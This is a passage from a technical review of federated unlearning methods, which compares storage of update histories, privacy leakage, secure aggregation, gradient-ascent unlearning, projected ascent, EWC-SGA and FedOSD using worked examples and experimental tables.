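*PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, Islam and Yeafi, 2026) checks every tenth round and stores it only if the clients' updates differ by more than a threshold. The experiments ran for 200 rounds, so the server kept at most 20. The paper describes this as reducing storage from O(T·d) to O(k·d), where T is the number of rounds, k the number stored and d the number of parameters, but it does not report how much space the method used. The formula also omits the number of clients, although each checkpoint in the printed algorithm contains the shared model and every participating client's update. With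 10 clients per round, as in the experiments, each checkpoint holds 11 vectors.

The published unlearning algorithm deletes the target client's updates, adds noise to the others and sums them, with no new training. It uses updates from at most a tenth of the original rounds, so the resulting model seems unlikely to be accurate. Unlearning also took 993 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,034 for FedEraser and 1,807 for retraining, but summing a few hundred stored vectors should be much faster. The experiments probably included steps missing from the published algorithm, so they are weak evidence of what the checkpoints can do on their own.

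### Compressing the updates

Lang, Helvits and Shlezinger (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Distributed Unlearning*, keep a compressed version of the history. They consider the case in which no client is available to help, so the server can only add up the remaining clients' old updates. Their method, MEDU, saves space in three ways:

- **Fewer clients:** the server stores the updates of a random selection of clients in each round.
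- **Fewer values:** it skips any block of parameters whose update has barely changed since it last stored that client.
- **Less precision:** it rounds the remaining values to a coarse grid. Before rounding it adds random noise, which it subtracts again when it reads the values back, so that rounding errors tend to cancel out.

The experiments used 25 clients with uneven data and 30 rounds of training. On MNIST, the compressed history gave about the same accuracy as the full one as long as it took up more than 40 per cent of the original space. On CIFAR-10, compressing the history more than tenfold sometimes improved the model. However, the uncompressed method was a weak baseline, about 11 percentage points less accurate than retraining on MNIST and more than 20 points less accurate on CIFAR-10.

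Lang and colleagues then let five clients train two of the compressed CIFAR-10 models further. The stored history took up 4.9 per cent of the original space for one model and 2 per cent for the other. Both models had an accuracy of about 49 per cent after one round and 67 per cent after ten, against 69.5 per cent for retraining. How much the history contributed is unclear, because the comparison does not include a model trained from random parameters for the same ten rounds.

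These percentages also overstate the saving somewhat, because they are measured against 8 bytes per parameter, and most systems use 4 or fewer. Compared with 4-byte storage, the smaller history takes up about 4 per cent of the space, so the 1.33 TB in the example would shrink to about 53 GB if the same saving applied.

A theorem also gives conditions under which compression adds no systematic error and the distance between the rebuilt and retrained models stays finite however long training lasts. The distance does not shrink to zero, even without compression. One condition is that every client's gradient approaches zero during training, which is unlikely when clients have different data and does not happen in the three-client example.

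A server could also divide its clients into groups, or shards, that each train their own model. A client's departure would then affect only its own shard's history. The server can encode that history and spread it over several machines, so that it can recover the history when some of them are offline. Each machine then stores less, but each shard's model learns from fewer clients.

### Keeping a summary

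FedEraser could work with a much smaller record. It reuses the first round's updates unchanged, so the server must store those in full, but for later rounds its formula uses only the length of each stored update. The server could therefore store one number per client for each later round. In the digit network example, this would reduce 1.33 TB to about 665 MB for the first round's updates and less than 1 MB for all the lengths. A version with a separate length for each layer of the network would still need only a few numbers per update. FedRecover, by contrast, needs a large history because it uses the whole gradient.

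Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, use the record only to decide which clients should retrain the model. For each client, the server stores two numbers and a running average of the direction of the client's updates to the network's final layer, weighted toward rounds in which the model is learning quickly. The record does not grow with the number of rounds, and for 100 clients and the digit network it would be about 2 MB.

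When a client leaves, the server looks for remaining clients whose updates usually agreed with the shared model's progress but had little in common with the departing client's updates. Only these clients retrain the model, for a few rounds. In the experiments, this took about 69 per cent less communication and 57 to 61 per cent less computation than full retraining. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining clients' data was up to 6.9 percentage points higher than with the best competing unlearning method.

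The summary takes far less storage, but it cannot replace any training. The method may also exclude clients whose data resembles the target client's, and these may be the only ones left with examples of a particular class. The experiments removed a client with deliberately false labels, so they do not show what happens when an ordinary hospital with a rare group of patients leaves.

### Stored updates can reveal data

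An update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it. Consider a layer that computes Wx + b from an input x, and suppose that the client trains on a single record. If the gradient of the loss with respect to b is the vector g, then the gradient with respect to W is

∂ℓ/∂W = g xᵀ

Each row of this matrix is the input multiplied by one entry of g. Anyone with both gradients can recover x exactly by dividing a row by its matching entry, as long as that entry is not zero. Real updates combine many records and training steps, which makes reconstruction much harder. Attackers have to search for inputs that would have produced a similar update.

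Jiang and colleagues list reconstruction and membership inference among the dangers of keeping old updates. Cao and colleagues argue that the extra risk depends on when an attacker gains control of the server. An attacker who controls it during training sees the updates anyway, but one who breaks in later would normally find only the final model. With FedRecover, the later attacker would also find the updates from every round. The risk lasts as long as the server keeps the history, which may be years if clients can ask to leave at any time.

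FedADP tries to reduce this risk with differential privacy. Before sending an update, each client limits the update's length and adds random noise. The noise also makes the model less accurate. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy after unlearning from 95.7 to 88 per cent. The method sets the strength of the protection separately for each round, but someone who obtains the history can combine many updates from the same client, so the overall protection is weaker than the protection for a single round.

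### Secure aggregation

Many federations are designed so that the server never has access to individual updates. With secure aggregation, clients mask their updates so that the server can read only the sum.

In the first round of the three-client example, A's update is +1, B's is +2 and C's is +6. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B choose 40, A and C choose 7, and B and C choose 15. A then sends 1 + 40 + 7 = 48, B sends 2 − 40 + 15 = −23, and C sends 6 − 7 − 15 = −16. When the server adds these messages, the secret numbers cancel and leave 9, which it divides by 3 to get the correct new model. The server learns nothing useful from the separate messages. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a much larger range and have extra steps for clients that lose their connection.

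A server that uses secure aggregation has no individual updates to store, so it cannot run FedRecover or the published version of FedEraser, or subtract the target client's updates. Most space-saving methods also fail, because they require the server to compare or compress individual updates. Turning off secure aggregation when a client leaves would be risky. Ng and colleagues warn that attackers may use the deletion phase to send poisoned updates or replay old ones, and say secure aggregation must stay active during unlearning and recovery.

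FedEraser could probably be adapted to work with secure aggregation. Each client knows the lengths of its own old updates, so it could store those lengths and correct its new updates itself before sending them. In the published algorithm the server makes this correction, but the formula doesn't require that. Clients would have to keep their records for as long as any client might leave, but a few thousand numbers take up little space on a phone.

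Even then, the sums could expose the target client's update. If the remaining clients restart from the original untrained model, A and B send +1 and +2 in the first round, and the server receives a total of 3. The old total was 9, so the server can work out that C's update was 6. Ordinary retraining from the same starting model has the same weakness. Random differences between training runs would make the result less exact, and a new random starting model would prevent this calculation.

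### The history after a deletion

FedEraser does not need the target client's own updates to rebuild the model, so the server can delete them immediately. However, Lang and colleagues point out that the remaining clients' updates still contain information about the target client.

In some cases the server could work out the deleted update exactly, because FedRecover's history includes the shared model from every round. In the example, the model moved from 0 to 3 in the first round, so the three updates averaged 3 and added up to 9. A's and B's stored updates add up to 3, which leaves 6 for C. The same subtraction works for larger models under federated averaging, as long as the server knows each client's weight. If several clients have left, the subtraction gives only their combined update.

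Deleting the old shared models would not protect C in this example. A always moves halfway towards its best value, so its first update of +1 from a model at 0 means that this value is 2. Its second update of −0.5 means that the model had reached 3, and C's update can then be calculated as before. Neural networks are far more complicated and harder to reverse, but the example shows that the remaining clients' updates can be enough to reveal deleted data.

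To fully honour a deletion request, the server would have to erase the old shared models and the remaining clients' old updates, including any backups. It could replace them with the models and updates produced during unlearning, which it will need when the next client leaves. With FedEraser, some of the old information would remain even then. For example, A's corrected update in the second round has the same length as A's original update, which was computed in training that included C. If B left next, FedEraser would use that length again.

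## Why gradient ascent damages the shared model

To raise the loss on its own data, the target client needs only the trained model and no stored history. Write u for the target client, Fᵤ for its loss and gᵤ for the gradient of that loss. One step of ascent is then

w ← w + ηgᵤ

Papers on federated unlearning use different sign conventions. Here g always means the gradient of a client's ordinary loss, so gradient ascent adds g and ordinary training subtracts it.

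### No natural end

In the three-client example, training settles at w = 6, and retraining without C would settle at 3. C's loss is ½(w − 12)², so its gradient at 6 is −6, and one ascent step with η = ½ moves the model to 3, which matches retraining only by coincidence. The next three steps take the model to −1.5, −8.25 and −18.4. C cannot determine when to stop from its own loss, because the right stopping point depends on A's and B's data, which C does not have.

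Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. Ordinary training moves towards the minimum loss of 0, reached when p is 1. The loss grows without limit as p approaches 0, so gradient ascent has no maximum to reach. Halimi and colleagues warn that unchecked ascent will probably leave the model little better than one with random parameters.

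### Does the gradient explode?

Papers often call this problem "gradient explosion". *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains it through the derivative of the loss with respect to p, which is −1/p. The magnitude of this derivative grows without bound as p approaches 0, and the paper concludes that the target client's gradient explodes too.

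That conclusion doesn't follow. A training step changes the model's parameters, and these affect p only through the logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each class before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z is the logit of the correct class, then dp/dz = p(1 − p), and the chain rule gives

d(−log p)/dz = −(1/p) · p(1 − p) = −(1 − p)

The factor 1/p cancels. The table shows the size of both derivatives as the model forgets.

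| p | Loss | Derivative with respect to p | Derivative with respect to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | −10 | −0.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | −100 | −0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | −1,000,000 | −0.999999 |

The push on the logit is weakest at the start, when the model still gives the right answer a high probability, and grows toward its limit of 1 as the model forgets. *CE-U* (2025), which deals with language models, argues that the push should instead be strong while that probability is high and weak afterwards.

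*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient ascent also raises each wrong answer's logit, in proportion to the probability that answer already has. Suppose a model gives a picture of a 7 the probabilities 0.90 for 7, 0.08 for 1 and 0.02 for 9. Ascent changes the three logits by −0.10, +0.08 and +0.02. The logit for 1 rises most, so its probability increases and the next step raises it even more. If this continues, the model will end up assigning almost all the probability to 1. A model that had never seen the picture would probably still classify it as a 7, or at worst be unsure.

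"Explosion" is accurate in one sense. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Forgetting* that if the loss grows without limit under ascent, so do the logits. The last layer computes the logits by multiplying its inputs by its weights. If the inputs stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. If the inputs are unbounded, the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because it is the bounded gradient with respect to the logits multiplied by the inputs. So the parameters or their gradients can blow up, but the cause is that ascent keeps pushing on the logits without end, not the 1/p in the derivative.

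Clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, prevents damage from occasional huge gradients but not from steady ascent, which moves the model just as far in more steps. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves for a simple classifier that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of ascent steps. The proof assumes that the examples to forget have little in common with one another.

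They also tested ascent on a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on the biographies of 200 invented authors. When they used it to make the model forget two of the authors, the model came closest to a retrained one at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. The best step at which to stop varied from task to task with no visible pattern. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that ascent destroys a language model's general abilities within tens of steps.

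These models were not federated, but the derivatives are the same for any classifier with cross-entropy loss. Pan and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a bounded loss whose gradient shrinks as forgetting proceeds, so their remedy addresses the problem even though their explanation is wrong. However, a shrinking gradient may leave forgetting incomplete. Yin and colleagues studied 14 other unlearning methods on language models of three sizes, and in 41 of 42 cases the final model still favoured the forgotten answers more than a retrained model did. They argue that thorough forgetting requires a method to keep lowering an answer's probability after it has become unlikely. Gradient ascent does this, but it needs a separate mechanism to limit it.

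### Projected gradient ascent

Halimi and colleagues set the limit by keeping the model close to a reference model that has learned from the other clients. The target client can compute this reference by itself. In the last round of training, the server averaged the N clients' local models into the shared model w. The target client knows w and its own local model wᵤ, so it can remove its share:

r = (Nw − wᵤ)/(N − 1)

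The result r is the average of the other clients' last local models. The formula assumes that every client took part in the last round and had equal weight. This is plausible for a few hospitals or banks, the setting the paper addresses, but not for millions of phones.

Unlearning then runs as follows:

1. The target client starts from its own last local model and takes an ascent step on a batch of its data.
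2. If the new model is further than a distance δ from r, the client moves it back to the nearest point within that distance. This is the projection.
3. The client repeats these steps until accuracy on a held-out part of its own data falls below a threshold τ, or until it has gone through the data five times.
4. It sends the model to the server, and the remaining clients train it for some ordinary rounds. This is the recovery training.

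In the three-client example, the local models after the last round are 4, 5 and 9, and the reference is (3 × 6 − 9)/2 = 4.5. With δ = 1, the model must stay between 3.5 and 5.5. Ascent pushes it to 3.5 in two steps and keeps it there. With δ = 1.5 it would stop at 3, which is the retrained value, and with δ = 3 it would stop at 1.5. The model always ends at the edge of the permitted region, so δ determines the result.

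The paper sets δ to a third of the average distance between r and ten random models, on the grounds that the unlearned model should stay closer to the reference than to a random model. This distance does not depend on how much the target client contributed. The threshold τ came from a search over values between 2 and 6, presumably per cent, which seems very low. At least a fifth of the target client's images in the main experiments were ordinary digits, and a retrained model would get nearly all of those right, so its accuracy on the client's data would be well above 6 per cent. The threshold therefore lets ascent continue far past the point that retraining would reach.

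*Subspace based Federated Unlearning* (2023) objects that the distance limit does not effectively guarantee the model's performance after unlearning. The limit restricts how far the model moves but not in which direction, and two models equally far from r can perform very differently for the remaining clients.

### What the experiments found

The first experiments used MNIST and the same digit network as McMahan and colleagues. The target client put a small pixel pattern on 66 per cent of its images in the test with five clients and 80 per cent in the test with ten, and labelled all of those images as 9. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and the backdoor success rate.

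| Model | Accuracy, 5 clients | Backdoor, 5 clients | Accuracy, 10 clients | Backdoor, 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1% | 89.5% | 98.8% | 92.3% |
| Reference model r | 98.2% | 81.1% | 98.8% | 89.5% |
| After ascent | 15.5% | 0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| After one recovery round | 94.1% | 10.0% | 94.3% | 8.7% |
| Retraining | 98.4% | 10.0% | 97.3% | 9.9% |

The reference model still responds to the trigger almost as often as the original. The other clients had started their last round from a model that already contained the backdoor, so leaving out the target client's final contribution removed very little. Simple subtraction fails because of the same dependence between clients.

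Ascent removes the backdoor completely, but it also removes most of the model's ability to recognise digits, even with the distance limit, the stopping rule and gradient clipping. With five clients, the model is only slightly better than guessing. One round of recovery training then restores accuracy to about 94 per cent. Retraining from random parameters took more than five rounds to reach a similar level, so the damaged model must still contain much of what it learned from the clients. Some of what it learned from the target client may also have survived, and Pan and colleagues found that forgotten behaviour can return during recovery training.

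Halimi and colleagues later added CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. In a second type of test, the target client held mirrored images with correct labels instead of images with a planted trigger. After five recovery rounds, the unlearned models were again about as accurate as retrained ones, and their accuracy on mirrored images had fallen to a level similar to that of the retrained models. Two membership inference attacks also did about as well against the unlearned models from the backdoor tests as against retrained ones.

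The largest saving in communication was 24 times in the backdoor tests and 5.8 times in the mirrored-image tests. On MNIST with five clients, the savings were much smaller:

| Test | Unlearning | Retraining | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | 167 MB | 453 MB | 2.7 times |
| Mirrored images | 566 MB | 1,039 MB | 1.8 times |

Clients had to send these amounts before the model reached 98.13 per cent accuracy. At 6.65 MB per update and with four remaining clients, the backdoor figures correspond to six rounds of recovery and 17 of retraining. The figures for the mirrored-image test correspond to 21 rounds of recovery and 39 of retraining. One recovery round may be enough to reach 94 per cent accuracy, but the last few percentage points take much longer.

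It is unclear why retraining took 17 rounds in one test and 39 in the other, since the remaining clients held ordinary digits in both and the target client plays no part in retraining. The accuracy target is close to the network's best, so different runs may reach it at quite different times. If so, the savings are only rough estimates.

All these experiments divided the images equally among the clients. Apart from the triggers and mirrored images, the clients presumably held much the same mix of data. The tests therefore do not cover cases where the target client is the only one with examples of some class, or where one remaining client resembles the target client far more than the others do. Accuracy on a common test set would also not reveal harm to a single client. Recovery training may be less effective when the remaining clients' updates conflict.

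### Protecting the parameters that others need

The distance limit treats all parameters alike. In *Federated Unlearning*, Leijie Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind the distillation method, instead protect the parameters that matter most to the remaining clients. They designed their method, EWC-SGA (elastic weight consolidation and stochastic gradient ascent), to remove single examples or whole classes as well as clients. *Graph Federated Unlearning for Privacy Preservation* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

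Elastic weight consolidation is a technique for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) gives the usual form, which adds a penalty to the loss for moving each parameter away from its old value. In unlearning, the penalty counts against the rise in the target client's loss, so the aim is to maximise

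Fᵤ(w) − λ Σⱼ sⱼ(wⱼ − wⱼ*)²

Here wⱼ* is the value of parameter j before unlearning, sⱼ measures how important that parameter is to the remaining clients, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. sⱼ is an entry of the Fisher information matrix, computed in practice as the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the correct answer with respect to that parameter. It is large when a small change in the parameter greatly changes how well the model predicts the remaining clients' data.

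The penalty acts like a spring, pulling each parameter back toward its starting value with a force that grows with its importance sⱼ and the distance it has moved. If ascent pushes two parameters with a constant force of 1 and λ = ½, the forces on each balance when it has moved by 1/sⱼ, so a parameter with importance 10 moves by 0.1 and one with importance 0.1 moves by 10. This gives ascent the stopping point it otherwise lacks, at least as long as the push stays roughly constant. The penalty doesn't restrain a parameter with no measured importance, which can keep moving.

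The remaining clients have to supply the importance values, because the target client doesn't have their data. In the hospital method, each client estimates the values from some of its records and sends them to the server with added noise. Each parameter has one value, so a client sends as much data as in an ordinary update. The method treats each parameter separately, so it misses damage that arises only when several change together.

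A more basic difficulty is that departing and remaining clients may rely on the same parameters. If a departing hospital and a remaining one both have X-rays of broken wrists, both depend on the parameters that detect fractures. A strong penalty then protects the remaining hospital but also prevents forgetting, while a weak one allows forgetting but leaves the remaining hospital with a less accurate model.

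### Which clients ascent harms

The effect on each remaining client follows from a short calculation. Let gᵢ be the gradient of client i's loss at the current model. For a small step, the loss changes by approximately the gradient multiplied by the step:

Fᵢ(w + ηgᵤ) ≈ Fᵢ(w) + η gᵢ·gᵤ

The dot product gᵢ·gᵤ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and then the step that unlearns the target client also raises client i's loss. Take a model with two parameters, a step size of η = 0.1 and a target client with gradient (1, 0):

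| Client | Gradient | Dot product with gᵤ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target client | (1, 0) | 1 | +0.10 |
| Client 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | +0.06 |
| Client 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.06 |

Client 1 suffers more than half as much damage as the target client, while client 2 gains by the same amount. Pan and colleagues call this kind of harm gradient conflict and define it as a negative dot product, because their method trains the target client on a reversed loss, which flips the sign of its gradient. With the signs used here, client i conflicts with unlearning when gᵢ·gᵤ is positive.

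Clients with similar data tend to have similar gradients, so gradient ascent does the most harm to the clients that most resemble the target client. A client with identical data has the same gradient, so its loss rises exactly as fast as the target client's. When all clients have similar data, ascent therefore harms all of them. When data is uneven, the harm varies between clients. If a children's hospital leaves, the other children's hospital in the federation is likely to suffer most, while a cardiac clinic may be barely affected.

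The first ascent step does not always harm the remaining clients. In the three-client example, the gradients at w = 6 are 4 for A, 2 for B and −6 for C. A's and B's gradients both have negative dot products with C's, so ascent on C's loss at first lowers theirs. At w = 3, the gradients are 1, −1 and −9. A small further step would still help A, whose best value is 2, but hurt B, whose best value of 4 is closer to C's. After the next full step, at w = −1.5, A's loss is 6.1 and B's is 15.1, compared with 0.5 each for the retrained model.

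The early benefit has a general cause. At a minimum of the joint loss, the clients' weighted gradients add up to zero, so the remaining clients' combined gradient points opposite to the target client's. A small enough ascent step on the target client's loss therefore lowers the remaining clients' average loss. Real networks rarely stop exactly at a minimum, but the calculation suggests that much of the damage comes from carrying the ascent too far.

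How far gradient ascent can go before it damages the shared model depends on what the remaining clients' data would have taught the model anyway. Halimi and colleagues left CIFAR-10 out of the mirrored-image test because the retrained model classified 71 per cent of mirrored photographs correctly, about the same as for ordinary ones. The remaining clients had no mirrored photographs, but a mirrored truck looks enough like an ordinary one for the model to recognise it. There was therefore almost nothing to forget, and continuing ascent until the model failed on mirrored trucks would have damaged its recognition of ordinary ones. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) criticises existing methods for largely overlooking how the data to forget relates to the data that remains.

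The MNIST results are roughly consistent with the calculation. Accuracy after ascent was 15.5 per cent when a third of the target client's images were ordinary digits like the other clients', and 46 per cent when only a fifth were. But the client in the first test also had twice as many images and could take about twice as many steps, which alone might explain the difference.

Ascent looks much better in theory when examples do not overlap. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) analyses the removal of one example from a small network. The step size depends on how much that example contributed to the trained model, so removing an example that contributed nothing changes nothing. This solves the stopping problem, but the analysis assumes that different examples have almost nothing in common, which also keeps the dot products small. That assumption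 fits poorly with hospitals that train a model together, because they usually do so when their data has a lot in common.

A developer who holds all the data can correct for conflict during ascent. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of unlearning for language models, describes several ways. The simplest adds an ordinary training step on the data to be kept. Others freeze the parameters needed for that data, or combine the two gradients so that the loss on the kept data falls while the loss on the data to be forgotten rises. *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* (2026) points out that a departing client cannot do any of this alone, because it has no access to the remaining clients' data.

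The server could detect conflict if the remaining clients sent it their gradients, and Pan and colleagues use such gradients to choose steps at right angles to all of them. But the server would need each gradient separately, and with secure aggregation it would receive only the sum, which for clients 1 and 2 is (0, 1.6). The dot product of this sum with (1, 0) is zero, so the server would find no conflict, even though the step raises client 1's loss by 0.06.

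## Controlled experiments with uneven client data

Pan and colleagues compared their own method, FedOSD, with methods from both families on several kinds of uneven data. FedOSD is a form of gradient ascent with three changes: it uses a loss that has a minimum, it steps at right angles to the remaining clients' gradients, and it keeps recovery training from leading back to the old model.

### A loss with an end point

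During unlearning, the target client replaces its usual loss, −log p, with

−log(1 − p/2)

and trains to lower it. As before, p is the probability the model gives the correct class. The new loss falls from about 0.69 at p = 1 to 0 at p = 0, so the process has an end point, which plain ascent lacks.

By the chain rule, an example's gradient under the new loss is its ordinary gradient multiplied by −p/(2 − p). Lowering the new loss is therefore gradient ascent on the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by p/(2 − p). The weight is 1 when the model is certain of the right answer and shrinks to 0 as the model forgets it. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the logit of the correct class.

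| p | Plain ascent | FedOSD's loss | The same loss without halving p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The push from FedOSD's loss starts as weak as that of plain ascent, peaks at about 0.17 and then fades. The formula halves p because the push at the start would otherwise be about a hundred times stronger, as the last column shows. When Pan and colleagues tried the loss without halving p, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.8 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

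### A step at right angles

The remaining clients also send their gradients in every unlearning round. The server removes any component of the target client's gradient that lies along these gradients, then rescales the remainder to the original length.

Take the target client and client 1 from the earlier example, with gradients gᵤ = (1, 0) and g₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and a dot product of 0.6. Since g₁ has length 1, the server calculates

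(1, 0) − 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The dot product of this step with g₁ is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so to first order the remaining client's loss does not change. The step has length 0.8, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6). With a step size of 0.1, the target client's loss rises by 0.08 instead of 0.10, and the remaining client's loss stays the same instead of rising by 0.06.

If a second remaining client has the gradient (−0.6, 0.8), the method fails, because no direction in a plane is at right angles to both gradients. A model with D parameters and m − 1 remaining clients has at least D − (m − 1) independent directions at right angles to all of the clients' gradients. FedOSD therefore needs far more parameters than clients. This is rarely a problem for neural networks, where ten clients may share a million parameters. In the earlier three-client example, the model has only one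 parameter, so FedOSD could not change it.

The target client's gradient, gᵤ, must also have a component outside the span of the other clients' gradients. It has none at an exact minimum of the joint loss, where the clients' weighted gradients sum to zero and gᵤ is therefore a linear combination of the others. In practice some component usually remains, because training stops short of such a minimum and FedOSD's weights change the gradient slightly. But the server scales this component up to full length however small it is, and a very small one may be mostly noise.

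### Keeping recovery training away from the old model

Pan and colleagues noticed that a backdoor often came back while the remaining clients were repairing the model. They call this "model reverting": the model moves back towards its old parameters and recovers what it had forgotten. They distinguish it from harmless relearning, in which the model gets better on the target client's data because the remaining clients have similar data. A retrained model would show the same improvement.

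In FedOSD, each remaining client checks whether its update would move the model back toward the original one. If so, the client removes the part of the update that points that way and scales the rest up to the full update's length. Suppose the original model is at (0, 0), the unlearned model is at (1, 0) and a client's update is (−0.6, 0.8). The first entry points straight back to the original model, so the client removes it, which leaves (0, 0.8), and sends the rescaled update (0, 1).

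This rule can also block a correct repair. In the three-client example, two steps of plain ascent take the model from 6 to −1.5, past the retrained value of 3. Updates from A and B would then move it back up towards 3, but that is also the direction of the old model, so the rule would cancel both. A large network can move in other directions, but the rule does not account for where the retrained model would be.

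The paper includes a proof that recovery training under this rule minimizes the remaining clients' average loss if their losses are smooth and strongly convex. The losses in the three-client example meet both conditions, yet the model would stay at −1.5. The proof assumes that the rule's changes average out to zero, which would be reasonable for random noise, but the rule always removes movement in the same direction.

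### The main experiment

Pan and colleagues trained image classifiers with ten clients and then removed one at random. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Depending on the experiment, each client held data from 20 per cent of the classes, data from 50 per cent of them, or a random share of all the data (IID). The removed client's images carried a trigger and false labels. The original model trained for 2,000 rounds. Unlearning could then take up to 100 rounds, and unlearning and recovery together up to 200.

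The comparison also includes FedRecovery and MoDe. FedRecovery, the method with a formal guarantee, subtracts a weighted sum of stored gradient differences from the model in a single step. MoDe trains a second model from scratch while using it to gradually update the old one.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 after unlearning but before any recovery training. Accuracy is the average over the nine remaining clients, with the standard deviation across them in brackets. Retraining and FedEraser have no separate recovery stage, so their figures are final.

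| Model | Accuracy, 2 classes each | Backdoor | Accuracy, 5 classes each | Backdoor | Accuracy, IID | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% (11.5) | 89.7% | 65.8% (1.6) | 75.4% | 73.1% (1.3) | 24.3% |
| Retraining | 50.7% (10.6) | 4.7% | 58.3% (14.9) | 0.9% | 51.1% (1.3) | 2.2% |
| FedEraser | 45.4% (15.8) | 9.8% | 57.1% (12.8) | 2.6% | 68.3% (1.2) | 1.6% |
| FedRecovery | 45.4% (33.7) | 15.6% | 47.6% (34.6) | 10.2% | 69.2% (1.7) | 1.5% |
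| MoDe | 25.6% (16.2) | 14.5% | 19.9% (11.9) | 6.6% | 48.1% (1.8) | 2.5% |
| EWC-SGA | 19.9% (37.2) | 0% | 38.1% (42.6) | 0% | 25.9% (1.0) | 1.8% |
| Projected ascent | 20.2% (37.3) | 0% | 38.8% (43.3) | 0% | 27.1% (1.3) | 1.9% |
| FedOSD | 54.9% (18.5) | 0% | 60.2% (17.5) | 0% | 69.6% (1.6) | 0% |

Both older forms of ascent removed the backdoor almost completely but badly damaged the model. Average accuracy also collapsed under IID data, so uneven data was not the main cause. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, projected ascent did worst under IID data, with accuracies of 10.5 and 1.7 per cent, close to random guessing. On MNIST, by contrast, the model kept 94.6 per cent accuracy under IID data but only 44 per cent with five classes per client.

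Uneven data made the damage unequal. With IID data, all the clients lost about the same amount of accuracy. When each client held five classes, accuracy after projected ascent ranged from 0 to 88.9 per cent. Before unlearning, it had ranged from 62.9 to 68.3 per cent, so some clients gained more than 20 points. The model probably stopped predicting the target client's classes. Clients that held those classes would then lose all their accuracy, while the others would gain because the model had fewer wrong classes to choose from.

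*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* reports a similar effect. It measures how unequally unlearning affects the remaining clients by the variance of their changes in loss. For projected ascent on CIFAR-10, this variance was 0.007 under IID data and 0.172 under uneven data, compared with 0.031 for retraining under uneven data.

These experiments varied how the data was divided among clients, which the original FedEraser experiments did not. Under IID data, FedEraser was within 0.2 percentage points of retraining on both MNIST and CIFAR-100. When each client held 20 per cent of the classes, it was 2.4 points behind on MNIST and 6.5 behind on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, FedEraser was well ahead of retraining under IID data, but it also did worse relative to retraining when the data was uneven. Fashion-MNIST showed no clear trend. The overall pattern is roughly what one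 would expect from a method that reuses the lengths of old updates.

FedRecovery left clients with very unequal accuracies, from 8.2 to 79.4 per cent, when they held five classes of CIFAR-10. It also failed to remove the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, where the attack still succeeded 50 to 69 per cent of the time. FedOSD did much better on average, but in the five-class test its worst-off client's accuracy fell from 62.9 to 43.3 per cent and returned to its old level only after recovery training.

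The paper repeats the five-class test with 20 and 50 clients. Accuracies after projected ascent remained very unequal, ranging from 4.5 to 85.5 per cent with 50 clients. These tests are less informative about forgetting, because one client among 50 could hardly plant a backdoor. The backdoor worked in 8.5 per cent of cases in the original model and 6.9 per cent in the retrained one.

### Which of FedOSD's changes matter

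Pan and colleagues measured how often unlearning conflicts with the remaining clients by counting, at each step, those whose loss would rise to first order. When each client held 20 per cent of the classes, projected ascent conflicted with an average of 7.4 of the nine remaining clients on MNIST and 7.9 on CIFAR-100. The figures for EWC-SGA were almost the same, so protecting important parameters did little to prevent conflict. FedOSD is designed to avoid these conflicts and had none.

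Fewer conflicts did not always mean less damage. FedRecovery conflicted with only one client on CIFAR-100, yet accuracy fell from 39.4 to 21.4 per cent. The number of conflicts does not measure how strong each conflict is or how far the model moves.

The paper also tests FedOSD with parts removed or replaced. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with five classes per client, before recovery training:

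| Version | Accuracy | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.8% | 75.4% |
| Full FedOSD | 60.2% | 0% |
| Plain ascent instead of the new loss | 22.4% | 0% |
| New loss, but no right-angle step | 39.1% | 0% |
| Random step at right angles that still unlearns | 56.6% | 0.9% |
| Step that lowers every client's loss | 69.7% | 33.1% |

The new loss matters more than the right-angle step. Removing the loss lowered the result by 38 percentage points, while removing the step lowered it by 21. The loss also mattered more on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100. Avoiding conflict protects the remaining clients only to first order, so it helps little if the steps are large or ascent continues too long. This supports the earlier calculation that much of the damage comes from carrying ascent too far.

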